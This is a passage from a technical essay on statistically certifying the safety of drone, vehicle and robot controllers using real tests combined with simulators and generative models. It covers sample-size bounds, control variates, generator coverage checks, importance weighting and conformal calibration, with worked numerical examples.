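*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) explains that repeating simulations reduces sampling uncertainty but leaves systematic modelling errors in place, so more simulation doesn't help. The minimum amount of real testing is a serious obstacle when failures must be very rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a similar limit for tests for harmful behaviour in AI systems. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100,000 will pass a test of 1,000 prompts 99% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from a harmless model. For harms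 this rare, the paper recommends seeking other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

### Choosing a controller and finding its failures

Generated scenarios are still useful before the real test, because the engineers can try thousands of designs in simulation, change them as often as they like, and then fly only the best one. The final test is still valid as long as the engineers did not use its real flights in the design.

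World models seem well suited to this kind of selection. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between robot policies' scores in a video world model and their scores in real evaluations. If the engineers instead compared 100 candidates in real flights and wanted a valid certificate for whichever passed, they would need to fly each candidate 11,508 times.

Selection matters because a controller can meet the target and still fail the test. A controller with a true violation probability of 0.05% has only a 3% chance of completing 6,905 flights without a violation, and one with a probability of 0.01% has a 50% chance. If the engineers decide beforehand to allow two violations, they need about 11,200 flights, but the 0.01% controller then passes about 90% of the time. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the same trade-off for AI systems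 that answer only when they are confident. With a permitted error rate of 10% and 50 groups to certify separately, they need 450 cases for an 80% chance of certifying a group whose true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if the rate is 9%. Improving a controller in simulation can therefore save many real flights, but it can't reduce the number below the minimum.

Engineers can also use generated scenarios to find failures without knowing the sampling distribution. If a generated gust brings the drone down, they can look for the cause, reproduce the gust in a wind tunnel and repair the controller. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that such a counterexample shows that failure is possible, but not whether the failure rate is acceptable. The repaired controller may also need its own certificate.

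A search for failures should favour variety over correct proportions. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines a cheap simulator with a few tests of the real system, and uses the differences between their results to choose scenarios likely to expose many kinds of failure. The real tests are necessary because the real system may fail in a scenario that looks safe in simulation. Since the method selects scenarios deliberately, the engineers can't put the results into the binomial formula.

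### Combining real and simulated outcomes

For more common problems, a simulator can make an estimate from real flights more precise. Suppose the engineers want to know how often the drone lands too hard. They make n real flights and replay each one in the simulator. They then simulate k more flights, with conditions drawn from the same real distribution. Let F be 1 if a real flight ends in a hard landing and 0 otherwise, and let G be the corresponding result in the simulator. For any fixed number b, they can use the estimate

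average of (F − bG) over the n pairs + average of bG over the k extra simulations.

The two terms containing b cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong. Statisticians call G a control variate. Setting b = 1 gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference, in which the extra simulations provide a first estimate and the pairs correct its bias.

The variance of the estimate is

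(Var F − 2b Cov(F, G) + b² Var G)/n + b² Var G/k.

Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var G. With this b, the variance is

(Var F/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 real flights end in a hard landing. When the same 100 flights are replayed in the simulator, 15 end in a hard landing, and 14 of those also did in reality. In 10,000 extra simulations, the rate is 12%. With b = 1, the estimate is 12% + (20% − 15%) = 17%. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the real flights alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take about 233 real flights.

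Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive this variance formula in *Sim2Val* and apply it to automated driving. To estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle, they reconstructed 138 real intersection episodes in a simulator and added 781 simulated ones. The real and simulated distances agreed so closely that the variance fell by 83%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real episodes. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator barely reduced the variance. Training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded velocity raised the correlation to 0.62.

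These savings are in variance, and turning a variance into a valid confidence interval is harder when there are few real cases. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference with intervals that are valid for any sample size. One of their tests measured how well a robot trained to put a tomato on a plate could handle other objects. They tried 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only. The correlation was 0.72, and the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same width from real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort by their measure of hardware savings. In another test the correlation was about −0.05, and adding simulations did not help.

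Real cases often can't be replayed exactly. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict real outcomes from a mixture of simulations, tests of older controllers and data from other robots, then uses the network's predictions in place of G. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, and errors in the network don't bias the estimate. But the estimate must still use cases from the conditions of deployment, including some with known real outcomes that weren't used in training.

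For rare violations, the minimum of 6,905 still applies. The real violation probability is at most the simulator's violation probability plus the probability that a flight fails in reality but passes in the simulator. Even if the simulator and reality agree on every pair, it takes 6,905 pairs to show that this last probability is at most 0.1%.

### Checks on the generator

To get a bound from fewer real flights, the engineers have to assume a limit on how much the generator can differ from the real world. Several checks can show that such an assumption is wrong, but each misses some kinds of error.

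The birthday test estimates a generator's variety by looking for duplicates in its samples. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, then s draws contain s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. Duplicates therefore become likely when s is around the square root of N. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposes the test for image generators, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that batches of about 400 faces from two generators contained near-duplicates at least half the time. This suggests an effective variety of somewhat over 100,000 faces. The estimate can be far too low if one output is very common. An image with a probability of 10% appears at least twice in 20 draws about 61% of the time, even if the generator can produce billions of others.

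The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the generator's next scenario will be of a type not yet seen. The engineers sort n scenarios into types, count the types that occur exactly once, and divide that count by n. This works because a type with probability p occurs exactly once in n scenarios with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that the type is absent from n − 1 scenarios and then appears in the next. If 30 types occur once in 10,000 scenarios, the next scenario has about a 0.3% chance of being of a new type.

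A type that the generator can't produce has p = 0 and adds nothing to this estimate, so both tests can still give excellent results if the generator never produces freezing rain. Sorting real cases into types is more informative. If the engineers list the types the generator produces and then find no others in 2,000 independent real cases, the share of real cases that belong to missing types is at most 0.35% at β = 0.001. If the types describe only the weather, the engineers can use weather records, which are much cheaper to collect than flights.

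Simulation-based calibration checks a method for computing a posterior. Engineers draw a world model from the prior, simulate data from it, and use the method to draw, say, nine world models from the posterior given those data. They then rank a parameter of the original model among the nine draws. If the method is exact, the original and the nine draws all come from the same posterior, so the histogram of ranks over many repetitions should be flat. The check can expose a Markov chain that misses a mode, even when the usual chain diagnostics look good, because the original model will sometimes lie in that mode.

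However, the check does not test the prior. If the prior excludes freezing rain, neither the simulated data nor the posterior draws will contain it, and the histogram can still be flat. A method that ignores the data and always draws from the prior also passes, because the original model is also a draw from the prior. In the road example, such a method would still put the probability of a slippery road at 50% after a skid, when the correct figure is 80%.

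A classifier two-sample test compares the generator with real data directly. The engineers train a classifier to distinguish real cases from generated ones, then measure its accuracy on new cases, half of them real. If the two distributions are equal, the accuracy should be about 50%. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of

½ + ½ × total variation distance.

If a classifier can tell generated scenarios from real ones with an accuracy clearly above 50%, that shows the two differ and gives a lower limit on the size of the difference. The test can't give an upper limit, even when accuracy is near 50%, because a better classifier might have found a larger difference.

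The test is also weak when the difference is rare. If the generator is perfect except that it omits freezing rain, and freezing rain occurs on 5% of real flights, the best classifier has an accuracy of 52.5%. For an even chance of detecting this at β = 0.001, the engineers need about 3,800 test cases. If freezing rain occurs on 0.1% of flights, the best accuracy is 50.05% and they need about 9.5 million. Someone who knew to look for freezing rain could discover the omission with a single real case of it.

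### Importance weights and their diagnostics

Weighting scenarios by the density ratio corrects a generator's wrong proportions, provided that the generator covers the target and the engineers know the ratio. The effective sample size for weighted scenarios is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the driving test where heavy fog made up 20% of the draws but only 1% of real driving, the weights are 0.05 in fog and about 1.24 otherwise. The effective sample size is 82% of the number of scenarios, so the correction loses little precision. If wind speeds in the generator and in service are both Gaussian with the same spread, but the mean in service is one standard deviation higher, the effective sample size is 37% of the number of scenarios. If the mean is three standard deviations higher, 10,000 scenarios have an effective sample size of only about one, because nearly all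 the weight falls on a few extreme winds.

A generator can have a high effective sample size and still miss part of the target. If it omits 5% of the target and has the right proportions elsewhere, every weight is 0.95 and the effective sample size equals the full number of scenarios. The average weight is more informative here, because it should be 1 if the generator covers the target, and any shortfall equals the missing share. This check requires the exact ratio. Engineers who know the ratio only up to a constant often rescale their weights to average 1, which removes this information.

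Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use importance weighting in a setting where the ratio is known. A safe old controller operates in the real environment, and engineers train a new one in a simulator. Both choose actions at random with known probabilities. The weight for a real trajectory is the product, over its steps, of the new controller's probability for each action divided by the old controller's. The engineers can therefore bound the new controller's average cost in the real environment before it has acted there. The simulator's quality affects how many real trajectories they need, but not whether the bound is valid.

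The method assumes a known limit on the product of the ratios and cuts off any weight above that limit. If the assumption is wrong, the cut makes the new controller look too safe. Tangri and Calliess check for this with the retained mass, which is the average weight after the cut. If the retained mass is 0.97 in a single-step task, the method may underestimate the violation probability by up to three percentage points.

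Allowing larger weights also increases the number of trajectories required. If a violation has a loss of 1 and the weights can't exceed 1, the method's formula requires at least 13,800 trajectories for a limit of 0.1% at β = 0.001. This is about twice the minimum because the method limits its bets to half the permitted size. If the weights can reach 10, the formula requires about 138,000 trajectories.

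An operator who keeps updating the controller also needs to limit the chance that any of the certificates is false. The simplest schedule that Tangri and Calliess describe gives 1/2 of the total confidence error to the first test, 1/6 to the second, 1/12 to the third, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are. With a total of 0.001 and ordinary real flights of each new controller, the first test would need 7,598 flights without a violation and the tenth 11,603. Their own method reduces the number of flights needed by reusing data and unused confidence error.

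### Conformal calibration on real flights

Conformal prediction can get a valid guarantee from a poor generator by measuring its errors on real cases. Suppose the generator predicts how far the drone will stray from its route. The engineers make m real flights that were not used to train the generator, and score each one as the actual distance minus the predicted distance. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the next flight's score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1/(m + 1).

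*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that this is a scenario problem with one decision variable. The engineers discard the r largest scores and choose the smallest threshold that is at least as large as every remaining score. A violation occurs when a new score exceeds the threshold. Over repeated sets of m flights, the threshold's violation probability follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and m − r. Its mean is (r + 1)/(m + 1), and the chance that it exceeds ε equals the Clopper-Pearson sum for a fixed controller with r violations in m scenarios.

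The average violation probability can be misleading for a single certificate. With 999 flights and no discarded scores, the average is 0.1%, the figure that basic conformal prediction reports. But the threshold from any one set of 999 flights has a 37% chance of having a violation probability above 0.1%. To reduce this chance to 0.001, the engineers again need 6,905 flights.

The exact sum also gives a much tighter bound than a general-purpose inequality when violations are rare. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) gives an example with 10 violations in 100 validation cases and a confidence error β of one in a million. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which uses the exact sum, is 30.5%, and the simpler Chernoff bound is 36.3%. With no violations in 6,905 cases and β = 0.001, the two bounds are 0.1% and 2.2%.

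Suppose the largest score in 6,905 flights is 3 metres. The engineers can then claim, at β = 0.001, that at most 0.1% of flights stray more than 3 metres further than predicted. A worse generator might give a threshold of 20 metres, but the claim would be equally valid. The engineers could approve only routes with enough clear space for the predicted distance plus the threshold. If their fixed rule approves half of all flights, at most 0.2% of the approved flights will exceed the threshold, since all the violations might fall in the approved half. The claim holds only for the controller that made the calibration flights, so a new controller requires new calibration flights.

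### A worked report

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* recommends that developers of simulation tools report the uncertainty in their results and the conditions under which those results apply. A report for the drone could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One controller, fixed before the test |
| Sampling distribution | One generator, trained once on earlier years' flights and sampled without guidance or filtering |
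| Independent units | 20,000 scenarios, conditionally independent given the trained generator |
| Result | No violation |
| Bound for the generator | 0.038%, with a confidence error of 0.0005 |
| Target distribution | A delivery picked at random from last year's records, flown by the new controller |
| Coverage check | 8,000 random draws from those records, none outside a list of weather types fixed beforehand |
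| Missing share | At most 0.095%, with a confidence error of 0.0005 |
| Assumed gap | Within the listed types, no scenario is more than twice as likely in service as in the generator, and the simulated drone crashes whenever the real one would |
| Bound for the target | 2 × 0.038% + 0.095% = 0.17%, with a total confidence error of 0.001 |

The report should also show how much the result depends on the assumed gap. If scenarios could be five times as likely in service, the bound would be 0.28%. If the simulator turned half of all crashes into safe landings, it would be 0.25%. Generating ten times as many scenarios with no violations would lower the bound only to 0.10%, because most of the remaining bound would come from the missing share.

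The company has also flown the new controller on 400 real deliveries picked at random, without a violation. These flights alone give a bound of 1.7% at β = 0.001. This bound is ten times as high, but it requires no assumption about the generator, so the report should state both figures.
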